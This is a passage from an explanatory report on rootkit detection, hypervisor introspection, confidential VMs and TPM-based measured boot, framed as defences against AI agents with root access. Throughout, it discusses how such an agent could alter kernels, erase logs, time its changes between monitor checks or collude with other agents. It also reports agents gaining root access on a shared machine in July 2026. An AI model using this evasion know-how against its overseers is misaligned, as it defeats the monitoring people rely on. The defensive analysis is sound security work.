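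One response is to check relationships between pieces of data. On a healthy system, for example, every process the kernel is scheduling should also be in the list it gives to users. Researchers call such rules invariants. *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (2023), a survey by Nadim, Lee and Akopian, lists research on tools that infer invariants automatically and enforce them. These tools can catch a previously unseen rootkit, but only if it breaks a rule the tool has learned.

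A rootkit may not need to change the operating system. Wang and colleagues found that most Windows rootkits in 2005 attached through the same extension points as ordinary software, so comparing the system's own code with known-good hashes would not have revealed them.

### Keeping rootkits out of the kernel

Once a rootkit is running in the kernel, anything a detector learns from that kernel is in doubt. For this reason, *Detecting Kernel-Level Rootkits*, by Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna (2004), proposes analysing each kernel module, a piece of code that extends the kernel, before it loads.

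Early attempts to prevent rootkits had mixed success. Davis describes one, the Integrity Protection Driver, which allowed only approved drivers to load into the Windows kernel. Rootkit developers found a way to load code that it did not monitor. The tool's developers closed that gap, but others published more, and by 2009 the tool had to cover more than eight entry points and had become relatively ineffective.

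Microsoft could build stronger protection into Windows itself. On 64-bit versions, the kernel refuses to load a driver without a digital signature from an approved organisation. A second feature, Kernel Patch Protection, guards the kernel's code and some important tables against modification. Davis calls this feature a major blow to rootkit authors and to antivirus companies, some of whose products had modified the kernel in similar ways.

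Mandatory signing matters for AI agents because it separates root access from control of the kernel. An agent with full administrative rights can install programs and change settings, but it cannot load its own kernel module unless it has a signing key, can turn off the signing requirement, or finds a flaw in code the kernel already accepts. Kernel Patch Protection provides a weaker separation because it runs on the same processor and with the same privileges as the code it guards against.

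*Unmasking the unseen*, a 2025 conference presentation, notes that enforced module signing blocks rootkits that load as modules. Where the administrator has not enforced signing, Linux may accept an unsigned module but, according to Elastic, writes a warning to its log and marks itself as "tainted". The warning names the module. If an administrator then can't find that module, it may be hiding itself.

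This also compares two views, one from before the rootkit took effect. It works only if the log entry reaches another machine before an agent can delete it.

### Detecting rootkits by their behaviour

A rootkit usually has to make the computer do extra work to hide something, and a detector can try to measure that work. Rutkowska's Patchfinder, an early example that Davis describes, counted the instructions that the kernel executed for common tasks and compared the totals with a baseline from when the computer started. Firewalls and other legitimate software also changed the totals, which caused false alarms. A rootkit could defeat Patchfinder by recognising that it was being traced.

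*Trace of the Times* (Landauer, Alton and colleagues, 2025) instead used probes inside the Linux kernel to time four functions while a program listed the files in a folder. A rootkit that hides files has to check each name, so the listing should take slightly longer.

Landauer and colleagues tested the method with one rootkit, which they wrote themselves, under five sets of conditions: a default set-up, folders with more files, longer file names, a different listing program and a heavily loaded machine. Each measurement, or batch, covered 100 runs of the listing program. For each set of conditions, the detector learned from 50 normal batches, then classified 100 other normal batches and 100 batches with the rootkit active. They repeated this with 100 random selections of the training data.

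The better of two versions missed at most 0.4% of rootkit batches under any of the conditions. Its median F1 score, which combines the share of rootkit batches caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 98.7%. It wrongly flagged 0.8% to 6.6% of normal batches, with the highest rate on the heavily loaded machine. The weaker version wrongly flagged up to 21.9% of them.

At these rates, a server that ran the better test once a minute would raise about 12 to 95 false alarms a day. The detector also flagged nearly every normal batch when it had learned under different conditions, although the default set-up and the longer file names could be swapped without this problem. Conditions on a busy server change from hour to hour, and an AI agent's work could make them even less predictable.

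Landauer and colleagues also tried a version that learns continuously from the 50 most recent batches. It reacted when the rootkit became active and again when the rootkit stopped. Such a detector detects changes from the recent past, so a rootkit that stayed in place long enough would become part of its baseline.

Two details make the test easier than real detection. The probes prevented one of the rootkit's two hiding methods from working, so the results cover only the other. The probes also recorded more function calls when the rootkit was active, so counting calls would have detected it. Landauer and colleagues did not use this clue because other rootkits might not produce it. They present their method as an addition to existing defences and argue that normal timing is hard for a rootkit to imitate.

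Ghodeshwar and colleagues looked for rootkits in the sequence of requests a program makes to Windows. They collected 40 rootkits and made ten altered versions of each. They then recorded what 310 of these 400 samples and 300 harmless programs did in an isolated virtual machine. Their best classifiers were about 97% accurate on data held back from training. Different versions of the system caught between 70 and all 90 of the remaining rootkit samples.

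The 90 samples are a weaker test than they appear because all of them were altered versions of the same 40 rootkits, so the classifier may have been trained on close variants of the samples it later caught. None were harmless programs, so this part of the test could not reveal false alarms. The system also classifies a program by running it in a laboratory, which helps screen software before installation but does not show whether a server already has a rootkit.

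Behavioural methods, like checks of kernel code, can miss rootkits that only manipulate the kernel's data. Ghodeshwar and colleagues describe an earlier detector by Singh and colleagues that used event counters built into the processor. It found rootkits that redirected the kernel's normal flow of execution but missed the data-only ones. Landauer and colleagues cite a survey in which Stühn and colleagues tested several common detection systems and found that none could reliably detect the various types of rootkit. *The Hidden Threat* (2024) examines Linux rootkits and the limits of current detection tools.

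### Rootkits that start first

A detector that starts with the operating system may start after a rootkit has already loaded. Landauer and colleagues describe Linux rootkits that load from the temporary file system used during start-up, before the main one is available. Others replace the kernel with a modified version and force a restart, or move the running operating system into a virtual machine they control. A tool like Patchfinder, which takes its baseline at start-up, would then include the rootkit in it.

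Starting from a clean disk still reveals changes to files on the original disk, because the altered kernel is not running and cannot hide them. This does not help if the rootkit is in the firmware, which runs before the computer loads anything from a disk. Wang and colleagues excluded firmware, boot sectors and graphics card memory from GhostBuster's scope. Secure Boot and measured boot address this problem by checking or recording each stage as the computer starts.

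A rootkit beneath the operating system still has to imitate the real hardware. Ramaswamy points out that this is hard to do faithfully, because the processor, its memory system and its timers all have quirks that software can test. A detector inside the system therefore has some chance of detecting the imitation, though monitors in the hypervisor or on a separate processor are better placed to do so.

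### Rootkits that use the kernel's own facilities

Some newer rootkits use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel after an automatic safety check, so they need neither an early start nor a kernel module. Engineers use eBPF to monitor performance, filter network traffic and detect intrusions. *Unmasking the unseen* gives TripleCross (2021) and Boopkit (2022) as examples of such rootkits. Boopkit can remove chosen processes from the list that the kernel returns without changing the kernel's file on disk or loading an unsigned module.

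These rootkits leave traces. Standard tools can list the eBPF programs that are running, and Elastic reports that Linux commonly logs the use of certain sensitive eBPF functions. An Elastic rule that looks for those entries detected Boopkit. But an alert still needs investigation, because legitimate monitoring tools sometimes use the same functions, and an agent with root access might load an eBPF program as an ordinary part of its job.

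Another facility, io_uring, lets programs submit input and output requests in batches. Many security tools watch individual system calls, which these requests bypass, so the tools detect less of what the program does even though the kernel gives them no false answers. Elastic notes that io_uring cannot start programs directly and that monitoring tools can record when a program uses it, though this record does not show which files the program read or changed.

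Many recent defences also depend on eBPF, including the timing probes that Landauer and colleagues used. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviewed 54 studies of security tools built on eBPF. The studies typically reported detection accuracies of 94% to 99%, with a median processing overhead of 2.4%. However, 52 of them did not address security weaknesses in eBPF itself. An agent that controls the kernel could also interfere with eBPF, and the tools would then report whatever data the agent let through.

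## Can a compromised system be inspected from outside?

A monitor that reads memory and disks without using the suspect kernel can find much of what a rootkit hides. Engineers have built such monitors on separate processors and in hypervisors, and have analysed saved copies of memory on other machines. All of these methods need accurate data from the suspect system and correct knowledge of how that system organises its data.

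### A separate processor

In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) put their monitor on an expansion card with its own processor and memory. The card plugged into a Linux server and used direct memory access, a standard feature that lets devices such as network cards read a computer's memory without the main processor. The kernel took no part in these reads, so a rootkit could not falsify them by changing the kernel's replies. The card sent its reports over a separate cable to an administrator's laptop, which could raise an alarm if the reports stopped.

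Copilot hashed the code of the kernel and its loaded modules, as well as the system call table, which holds the addresses of the functions that handle programs' requests. It computed the first hashes when the server was believed to be clean, then recomputed them every 30 seconds and reported any differences for an administrator to judge.

Copilot looked for changes that would make the kernel jump to a rootkit's code, such as changes to the system call table. It had no reliable way to recognise the code itself because, on the processors of the time, newly added code looked like any other data in memory.

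Petroni and colleagues installed 12 publicly available rootkits, and Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds. Copilot's reads competed with a web server's own use of memory, but checks every 30 seconds reduced the server's throughput by only 0.84%. Checks every 5 seconds reduced it by 3.8%, and continuous checking by 13.5%.

The Copilot prototype hashed only one of Linux's many tables of function addresses, which the researchers acknowledged left many opportunities for a clever rootkit. It also ignored data that changes constantly, such as the list of processes, so it would have missed a rootkit like FU. If the server had already been compromised when Copilot computed its first hashes, Copilot would have treated the rootkit as normal.

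Zhou, Zhang and colleagues later avoided the extra card by using a small processor that Intel already builds into its computers (*A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*).

### Changes that fall between checks

A rootkit could alter the kernel just after one of Copilot's checks and restore it before the next. Petroni and colleagues suggested making the intervals random so that an intruder could not predict them. If a monitor checks memory at one random moment in every 30 seconds, it has a 10% chance of catching a change that lasts for 3 of those seconds. If the intruder makes the same change in ten separate intervals, the chance of at least one detection rises to about 65%.

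Random checks therefore work well against an intruder who needs to hide repeatedly, but they are likely to miss one who hides only once. Petroni and colleagues considered a 30-second interval between checks very conservative because intruders typically broke in and then returned days or weeks later. An AI agent may finish its whole task in minutes and might need the kernel to return false results for only a few seconds.

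Copilot also could not pause the server while reading its memory. If the kernel was updating data at that moment, the card might read part of the old version and part of the new one. Reading again solves this for data that rarely changes, but the list of processes changes so often that a second reading may have the same problem.

A monitor can instead respond to changes as they happen. *KI-Mon*, by Lee, Moon and colleagues, describes a hardware monitor that is triggered by events instead of a timer and is designed for kernel data that legitimately changes. A hypervisor can do this without special hardware.

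### Watching from the hypervisor

In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum moved the monitor into the hypervisor and named the method virtual machine introspection. A hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory, its processor registers and its device state. It can also pause the machine, which gives the monitor a consistent view, and intercept some operations before they take effect.

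Their prototype, Livewire, used a modified version of the commercial hypervisor VMware Workstation and ran six kinds of check on a Linux virtual machine. One, a cross-view comparison, compared the processes recorded in kernel memory with those listed by the machine's own commands. Another hashed the code of running programs, which can reveal a change made in memory but not in the file on disk.

A third check made the kernel's code and system call table read-only. The hypervisor enforced this, so even code running inside the kernel could not remove the restriction. If anything tried to write to the protected memory, the hypervisor halted the virtual machine. In tests with real attack tools, this check stopped all three kernel rootkits from installing themselves, and it caused no measurable slowdown when nothing triggered it. The check protected this memory continuously, but the method cannot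 simply be extended to data that the kernel has to change as it works.

Livewire also searched all of memory for byte patterns from known attack tools. It found every tool it had a pattern for, sometimes before the tool had run, because downloading it had left a copy in memory. Some patterns were too general at first. The word "adore", the name of a rootkit, worked for searching a few selected files but caused false alarms in a search of all memory.

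This design moves trust from the kernel to the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that a hypervisor deserves more trust because it is simpler, and they cited two research hypervisors of about 30,000 lines of code. Their prototype, Livewire, ran on top of a full Linux system, so it depended on much more code. An agent with root access on the host may also be able to alter both the hypervisor and the monitor.

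An intruder can also attack the monitor through the data it reads. A list that loops back on itself could make the monitor run forever if it doesn't check for loops, and malformed data could exploit a flaw in its code. Garfinkel and Rosenblum recommended giving the part that interprets the virtual machine's memory as few privileges as possible.

### The semantic gap

A monitor in the hypervisor receives numbered pages of memory and blocks of disk, and has to work out which processes and files they represent. Researchers call this difference between the raw data and its meaning the semantic gap.

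To list the processes on a Linux machine, for example, the monitor looks up the address of one process record in a table made when the kernel was built. It converts this address into a location in physical memory and reads the record there. Each record contains the process's name and a pointer to the next record, both at fixed distances from the start of the record. The monitor follows these pointers until it returns to the first record. If a different version of the kernel stores the name eight bytes further along, the monitor will read the wrong bytes.

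*Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and Xu, 2007) presented VMwatcher, which uses an operating system's own data definitions as templates for interpreting raw memory and disks. It worked with four hypervisors and several versions of Windows and Linux. It also let ordinary security software, such as an antivirus program, scan the reconstructed files from outside the virtual machine.

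Jiang and colleagues tested VMwatcher on more than ten Windows rootkits and about a dozen for Linux. They compared the view from inside each virtual machine with the view from outside, and found the hidden files or processes in every case. In one test, the FU rootkit hid a file-transfer program from the Windows Task Manager, but VMwatcher still listed it. On Windows, VMwatcher searches memory for a byte pattern that marks process records, so it does not depend on the list from which FU removes them.

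In another test, the researchers put two rootkits on a Windows machine but ran only one, Hacker Defender. Symantec's antivirus program found only the inactive rootkit when running inside the machine, but found both when running outside it. The difference between the two scans showed which rootkit was active.

All seven security products that were timed scanned faster from outside the virtual machine than from inside, which the researchers attribute to slower disk access inside and more memory outside. VMwatcher had to search a Windows machine's memory for the data it needed, so interpreting that memory took 10 seconds with 128 megabytes and 80 seconds with a gigabyte. On Linux, where the addresses were available in advance, it took no more than half a second regardless of the amount of memory.

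The templates describe the operating system as its developers built it, so they may be inaccurate if an intruder has changed the system. Jiang and colleagues give the example of malware that makes the kernel schedule hidden processes from a separate list. VMwatcher would interpret the original list correctly, but that list would omit the hidden processes. This malware would have to alter the kernel's code, so a hash of the code would reveal the change. An outside monitor therefore needs to check that the kernel still works as expected before relying on its interpretation of the kernel's data.

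If the test server described earlier were a virtual machine, a monitor in the hypervisor could find two of the agent's three changes. It could hash the replaced monitoring program on the virtual disk, compare the kernel's code with an approved copy, and list the hidden file. Jiang and colleagues ran the file checker Tripwire from outside the virtual machine. The deleted log entries are harder to detect, because reading the disk accurately does not show what used to be on it.

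### Saved copies of memory

Investigators can also copy a computer's memory and analyse the copy elsewhere. The analysis has the same semantic gap as live introspection and can use many of the same tools. Livewire's interpreter, for instance, was a modified version of a program for examining the memory of crashed Linux systems.

Once a copy of a computer's memory is on another machine, an agent on the original computer can no longer alter it. Analysts can also run new checks on the copy later, whereas they cannot recover the memory's contents from a monitor that stores only hashes.

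The reliability of a memory copy depends on how it was made. If a program inside the suspect machine collects the memory, an intruder who controls the kernel can interfere with the program or its results. A hypervisor can make a more reliable copy by pausing the virtual machine and saving its complete state. Even then, the copy records a single moment, so a change the intruder has already reversed may leave no trace in it.

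### Rootkits beneath the operating system

An intruder can also exploit the hypervisor's position. In 2006, researchers from the University of Michigan and Microsoft Research presented SubVirt, a prototype rootkit that installed a hypervisor beneath an existing operating system. After a restart, the original system ran inside a virtual machine that the intruder controlled. Later that year, Rutkowska demonstrated Blue Pill, which used virtualisation features in AMD processors to move a running copy of Windows into a virtual machine without a restart. She argued that such malware could be undetectable because it did not have to change the operating system's code or data.

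Garfinkel and three colleagues replied in 2007 that hiding a hypervisor perfectly was impractical. Developers design hypervisors to run existing software correctly and quickly, which does not require imitating a physical computer exactly. An intruder would have to disguise every remaining difference in processor behaviour, memory and timing, because finding any one of them would expose the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already written in 2003, about their own monitor, that timing differences made a hypervisor almost impossible to conceal.

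The reply argues persuasively that software can detect a hypervisor, but that does not settle whether it can detect a rootkit. Many servers now run as virtual machines, so finding a hypervisor on one of them is normal. The administrator still needs to know whether it is the approved hypervisor, which requires evidence from the layers beneath it or from how the machine started.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent trying to find out whether anyone is watching it. It can probably tell that it is in a virtual machine, but virtual machines are so common that this reveals little. However, Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that timing might also reveal a monitor's activity, which could help an intruder predict the monitor's checks.

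### Confidential virtual machines

Introspection requires the owner of a virtual machine to trust whoever runs the hypervisor, usually a cloud company. Some customers do not want to trust that operator with their medical records, financial data or AI models. Processor makers responded with confidential virtual machines, in which the hardware protects memory and registers from the host. Intel's version encrypts the virtual machine's memory, isolates its registers and places a module between it and the host, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. AMD and Arm have their own versions.

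A confidential virtual machine hides its memory from every program on the host, including a security monitor. It still runs an ordinary operating system, so an intruder can break into it or an agent can misuse root access, but the hypervisor can no longer read the memory where a rootkit might be hiding. Moving the monitor inside the virtual machine would restore its access to memory but also expose it to the intruder.

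*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) gets around this on AMD processors, which can divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels. It puts a small monitor at the highest level and moves the operating system to a lower one. The monitor can read all of the machine's memory and registers, and even an intruder who controls the kernel cannot alter the monitor. The machine's owner sends requests to the monitor over an encrypted connection and uses attestation to check that the genuine monitor is replying. The cloud company's hypervisor relays the messages but cannot read them.

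They tested the system on a Dell server with an AMD processor, using four Linux rootkits: Sutekh, Spy, Diamorphine and Randkit. They wrote checks for each rootkit, such as one that looked for system call table entries pointing outside the kernel's normal code. The checks detected all four rootkits and took a median of 131 to 282 milliseconds when the owner connected from another computer. In a separate set of ten general checks, the remote system took on average 20% longer than a conventional monitor that ran on the same host as an unprotected virtual machine. The remote system added no work when the owner was not inspecting anything.

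The monitor could also stop rootkits during installation by intercepting writes to important kernel data. Each intercepted write took between about 1 and 45 milliseconds with a remote owner, compared with 13 microseconds for the conventional monitor in an ordinary virtual machine. Schwarz and Rossow therefore recommend intercepting writes only to critical data that rarely changes.

00SEVen still needs the hypervisor to schedule the monitor. A dishonest hypervisor could delay an inspection and warn the intruder, who would have time to remove the evidence. Schwarz and Rossow exclude such cooperation from their threat model, although they note that long delays would look suspicious to the owner. The exclusion is reasonable if the intruder and the cloud company are strangers, but less safe with AI agents that can work together. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when some of them also gained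 root access on a machine that ran other jobs. If agents controlled both the virtual machine and its host, they could cooperate in this way.

*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this problem on Arm's design. Arm has no equivalent of AMD's privilege levels within a confidential virtual machine, so *RealmEye* places its monitor in the Realm Management Monitor, the trusted software that manages all such machines on a host. Nothing has to run inside the machine under inspection. In one mode, the monitor schedules its own scans and freezes the virtual machine during each one, so the hypervisor receives no request that it could use to warn an intruder. The hypervisor can still keep the virtual machine from running or block the results.

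RealmEye also relies less than 00SEVen on outside information about the kernel. 00SEVen's owner supplies a table of kernel addresses, but RealmEye finds the system call table by starting from a processor register and searching for a long run of addresses that point to kernel code.

The evidence for RealmEye is more limited. Qu and colleagues tested it against one rootkit, Diamorphine, and it detected both the hidden process and the two redirected system calls. They explain that Diamorphine hides a process from users but leaves it in the kernel's own list, which RealmEye reads. The test therefore provides little evidence about rootkits that change that list.

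The prototype ran on a simulator because no commercial hardware with Arm's design was available. Listing 50 processes took about 1.2 million processor cycles, and finding and checking the system call table took about 192 million. The simulator did not model the processor's caches, so these figures can't be converted into reliable times for a real server. The prototype also used a fixed encryption key that a finished product would have to replace. Adding the monitor to the Realm Management Monitor is also risky because a flaw in that software could affect every confidential virtual machine on the host.

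Qu and colleagues write that they know of no public work on introspection for Intel's confidential machines, but *TETD*, presented in 2025, describes a method that can be used for it. The method has the hypervisor set aside resources for running trusted code, instead of dividing the machine into privilege levels. This protects the code even if an intruder controls all the other software inside the machine, but the owner has to trust the hypervisor to carry out the separation correctly.

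## How does a computer prove which software it started?

Measured boot gives an administrator evidence of whether a machine started the approved hypervisor or kernel. As a computer starts, each program records a hash of the next program before running it. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or an isolated part of the processor, stores these records where later software cannot overwrite them. It also signs reports of them for an outside party.

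The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* is the main specification for these modules. The group is an industry association that has worked on the TPM since 1999. It published the latest version, 185, in March 2026.

### From the first code to the kernel

When the power comes on, the processor runs a small piece of code that the manufacturer has protected against changes. This code computes a hash of the main firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), and the bootloader does the same for the kernel. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), each stage should measure everything security-sensitive in the next one, including its code, configuration and credentials.

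Each stage has to measure the next one before handing over control. If an agent has altered the bootloader on disk, the unaltered firmware hashes it at the next start and records the hash in the TPM before any of the bootloader's code runs. The altered code cannot remove that hash once it takes control.

Nothing measures the first code that runs, which makes it the root of trust for measurement. Ideally it would only take the first measurement, but the Trusted Computing Group explains that many processors have to load internal instructions and set up their memory controller before they can measure anything. Those steps become part of the root of trust too. A manufacturer can make the code permanent, so nobody can fix its bugs. Alternatively, it can allow updates that only it can authorise.

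The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) requires an outside party to vouch for every root of trust, because nobody could detect its misbehaviour from the evidence it produces. The draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) adds that some of this trust has to come from design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that the TPM depends on another component to collect measurements and supply them. If a program sends the TPM a hash, the TPM cannot check that the hash belongs to the software that runs next.

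### The extend rule

The TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which a PC normally has 24. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, which replaces the old value according to this rule:

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

H is a hash function, and the two vertical bars mean the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. With SHA-256, the TPM hashes 512 bits and stores the 256-bit result. The registers used during start-up normally begin at zero and reset only when the computer restarts.

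If f, b and k are the hashes of the firmware, bootloader and kernel, and all three go into one register, its value changes as follows:

P1 = H(0 || f)

P2 = H(P1 || b)

P3 = H(P2 || k)

The final value, P3, depends on all three measurements and their order. A toy version replaces SHA-256 with a simpler rule that multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements of 41, 27 and 68. An agent then alters the bootloader, which changes its measurement from 27 to 28.

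| Stage measured | Approved software | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 3 × 0 + 41 = 41 | 3 × 0 + 41 = 41 |
| Bootloader | 3 × 41 + 27 = 150, so 50 | 3 × 41 + 28 = 151, so 51 |
| Kernel | 3 × 50 + 68 = 218, so 18 | 3 × 51 + 68 = 221, so 21 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the register ends at 21 instead of 18 because the earlier difference carries forward.

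The altered bootloader might try to restore the register's approved value by extending it again. This is easy in the toy version, where an extra measurement of 55 turns 21 back into 18. With SHA-256, the bootloader would need to find a value x for which H(altered P3 || x) equals the approved P3. Nobody knows a practical way to find one, and guessing would take around 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits. Restarting the computer would reset the register, but the firmware would then measure the altered bootloader again.

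The altered bootloader can still give the TPM false information about later stages, for example by sending the hash of the approved kernel and then starting a different one. Any measurements after an unapproved hash are therefore unreliable, but the unapproved hash itself stays on record.

Computers spread their measurements over several PCRs so that a change to one stage doesn't affect the values for all the others. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, published by the open-source firmware project TianoCore, lists PCR 0 as covering the firmware's code, PCR 1 the computer's configuration and PCR 4 the code that selects what to start. According to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, the widely used bootloader GRUB uses PCR 8 to record its own commands and the settings it passes to the kernel. Those settings matter because they can weaken the kernel's protections even when the kernel file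 is the approved one.

### The event log and its replay

A PCR value alone can show that something differs from the approved start-up, but not what differs. So the start-up software also keeps an event log, which lists every measurement and the PCR that received it. An entry may include a description such as "GRUB version 2.06".

The log is in ordinary storage, where an agent with root access can edit it. To detect edits, an outside party replays the log. It starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each listed hash in order, and compares the result with the value in the TPM.

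In the toy example, the accurate log for the altered server reads 41, 28, 68. Replaying it gives 21, which matches the register, and the checker can then see that 28 is not the measurement of an approved bootloader. If the agent changes the 28 in the log to 27, the replay gives 18 and no longer matches. If the agent deletes the log, the server fails the check for lack of evidence.

A matching replay confirms the hashes in the log and their order, but not every description beside them, so the checker should identify software by its hash.

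The log also marks where the firmware's part ends. Documentation from Dasharo, another firmware project, lists the entries the firmware adds as the operating system takes over. According to the documentation, the firmware mainly uses PCRs 0 to 7, and PCRs 8 to 15 are for the operating system. Linux can keep measuring files after this point, but only if an administrator configures it to.

### The quote

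An outside party receives the log and the PCR values through the server's software, which an agent may control, so the TPM signs the PCR values in a statement called a quote.

The outside party, or verifier, chooses a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server with a list of the PCRs it wants. The server's software passes the request to the TPM. The TPM hashes the chosen PCR values together, adds the nonce and some details about itself, and signs the result to produce a quote. The server returns the quote and the event log. The verifier then checks the signature and the nonce, replays the log, and compares each hash with the approved ones.

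The reference page *TPM2 Quote* lists the full contents of a quote. Besides the nonce and the hash of the PCR values, a quote identifies the signing key, the selected PCRs and the TPM's firmware version. It also includes a clock reading and counts of the TPM's resets and restarts.

The counts can expose a change that the PCRs no longer show. Suppose an agent starts the server with an altered kernel, uses it for an hour, then puts the approved kernel back and restarts the server. The PCRs again have their approved values, but the reset count has gone up since the last quote. The increase doesn't show what ran in between, but it would give an administrator who had not ordered any restarts a reason to investigate.

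A nonce prevents the agent from saving a quote from before its changes and sending it again later, because the verifier can be sure that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier chose the nonce. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in signed evidence may be much older than the signature. If a server started in June and has run ever since, a quote made in December has a fresh signature over start-up measurements from June. The Trusted Computing Group calls evidence stale as soon as the measured software has changed. A nonce does not prevent staleness, and the only remedy is to measure the software again.

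### The key that signs the quote

An agent that can use an ordinary signing key can sign any false statement. The TPM avoids this problem by signing quotes with an attestation key whose private half never leaves the TPM. The key is also restricted so that, according to the Trusted Computing Group, the TPM will not use it to sign a forged quote written outside the TPM. An agent with root access can request any number of quotes, but each one will contain the real PCR values.

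The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, since an agent could create a key in ordinary software and sign a false quote with it. A TPM usually comes with another key, the endorsement key, and a certificate for it from the manufacturer. To protect users' privacy, the endorsement key can decrypt data but cannot sign quotes.

A certificate authority can link the endorsement key to the attestation key with a challenge. It encrypts a secret that a TPM can recover only if it holds both keys. When the server returns the secret, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key. According to Microsoft's *1.1 Glossary*, this certificate shows that the key is associated with a valid TPM. Routers and other equipment without an individual user can skip the challenge, because the manufacturer can install and certify the attestation key in the factory.

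A certificate of this kind may not show which machine the TPM is in. The Trusted Computing Group warns that proof of integrity has little value if a compromised device can pass off the identity and evidence of a sound one as its own. A company can deal with this by recording each server's key at installation and accepting quotes for that server only if they are signed with that key.

Quotes also depend on signature algorithms that a large quantum computer might one day break. Version 185 of the specification adds ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM for endorsement keys, both intended to withstand such an attack. In *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group expects the industry to take some time to move fully to such algorithms.

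Many virtual machines have a virtual TPM, which is software that accepts the same commands as a physical one. It often runs in the hypervisor, and the Trusted Computing Group says nobody should assume it has a hardware root of trust. An agent that controls the host may also control the virtual TPM, so the host needs its own measured boot and TPM.

### Who supplies and checks the evidence

RFC 9334 (Birkholz and colleagues) defines the roles of attester, verifier and relying party introduced earlier. The table applies these three roles and two others to the test server.

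| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Example for the test server |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server, including its TPM and the software that measures each stage |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | An attestation service on another machine |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The service that gives servers their passwords and keys |
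| Endorser | Vouches for what the evidence cannot show | The manufacturers of the TPM and the server |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The suppliers of the firmware and the operating system |

One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a company that builds its own kernel would provide the kernel's reference values. Suppliers can publish reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, and each software release needs new ones.

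The verifier can pass on its result in two ways. In the "passport" model, it gives a signed result to the server, which can show it to several relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. A passport avoids repeated verification, but an agent could tamper with the server after the verifier issues it, so the relying party must decide how old a result it will accept.

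An agent with root access can stop the server from answering, but this should not help it, because in RFC 9334 the relying party treats an attester as non-compliant until it receives an acceptable result. An agent would gain much more from access to the verifier's reference values or rules. RFC 9334 stresses that the verifier has to obtain its rules securely.

Somebody also has to act on the verifier's results. The Trusted Computing Group notes in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs its results where nobody looks.

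### Secure Boot refuses, measured boot records

Many computers use a separate protection, Secure Boot, alongside measured boot. The firmware holds one list of trusted signing keys and approved hashes, and another of keys and hashes it must reject. Before starting a bootloader, the firmware checks it against both lists and refuses to run it if the check fails. The bootloader can check the kernel in a similar way. In an early version of this idea, a 1998 prototype by Arbaugh and colleagues, each layer checked a signature on the next.

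Measured boot records the hash of each piece of software but never blocks it from running. An altered kernel will still start, and the verifier has to detect the change from the recorded hash.

Suppose an operating system's supplier has signed two versions of a kernel, and the older one has a known security flaw. Secure Boot accepts both until somebody adds the older version to the list of rejected software. The two versions have different hashes, so a verifier that approves only the new one can reject a server that started the old one. However, Secure Boot acts immediately and works without a network or a verifier.

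Secure Boot alone also gives an outside party no evidence that it was on. Measured boot can provide that evidence because PCR 7 records the Secure Boot policy and which authority approved the software. If an agent turned Secure Boot off, PCR 7 would have a different value after the next restart.

### Secrets that depend on the start-up state

The TPM can also check PCR values itself, without an outside verifier. An administrator can "seal" a secret, such as the key that decrypts the server's disk, to particular PCR values. The TPM then releases the secret only if its current PCRs match those values. If the server starts with an altered bootloader, the PCRs differ, so the TPM withholds the key and the disk stays encrypted.

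A secret can be sealed so that a server can use it only if the server started in the expected state. The Trusted Computing Group calls proving the server's state this way implicit attestation. The relying party depends on an endorser to tell it that the secret was sealed like this. Without that information, use of the secret would prove only that the server had it.

A legitimate firmware update changes the PCR values, so the TPM will no longer release a secret sealed to the old ones. The administrator must either seal the secret again to the new values or seal it from the start under a rule that accepts any values signed with a chosen key. The second method is more convenient, but anyone who controls that key can approve altered software.

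Sealing also offers little protection from an agent that gains root access after a normal start. The PCRs still have the approved values, so the TPM may release the secret to the agent, and the kernel probably already has a copy in memory. Start-up software can prevent the TPM from releasing the secret again by extending one of the PCRs as soon as it has used the secret. The PCRs then won't match the approved values until the next restart.

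Small devices without a TPM can get a similar effect from a design called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). The processor contains a secret that only the first code to run can read. That code hashes the secret together with a measurement of the next stage, passes on the result and hides the original until the next restart. Each later stage does the same with the value it received. If anyone alters a stage of the firmware, the secrets for that stage and every later one change, along with any keys the device derives from them.

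A server can contain a TPM for the main processor and DICE in its disk or network controllers. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a "device" often consists of many small computers, each with its own root of trust. A quote from the main TPM doesn't automatically cover the other computers.

### What a valid quote proves

A valid quote proves only that a TPM with a certified key held certain PCR values at some time after the verifier chose its nonce. If replaying the event log produces those values, the verifier can also determine which hashes the TPM had received in those PCRs since the last restart, and in what order.

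To conclude that the server started the approved software, the verifier has to make further assumptions:

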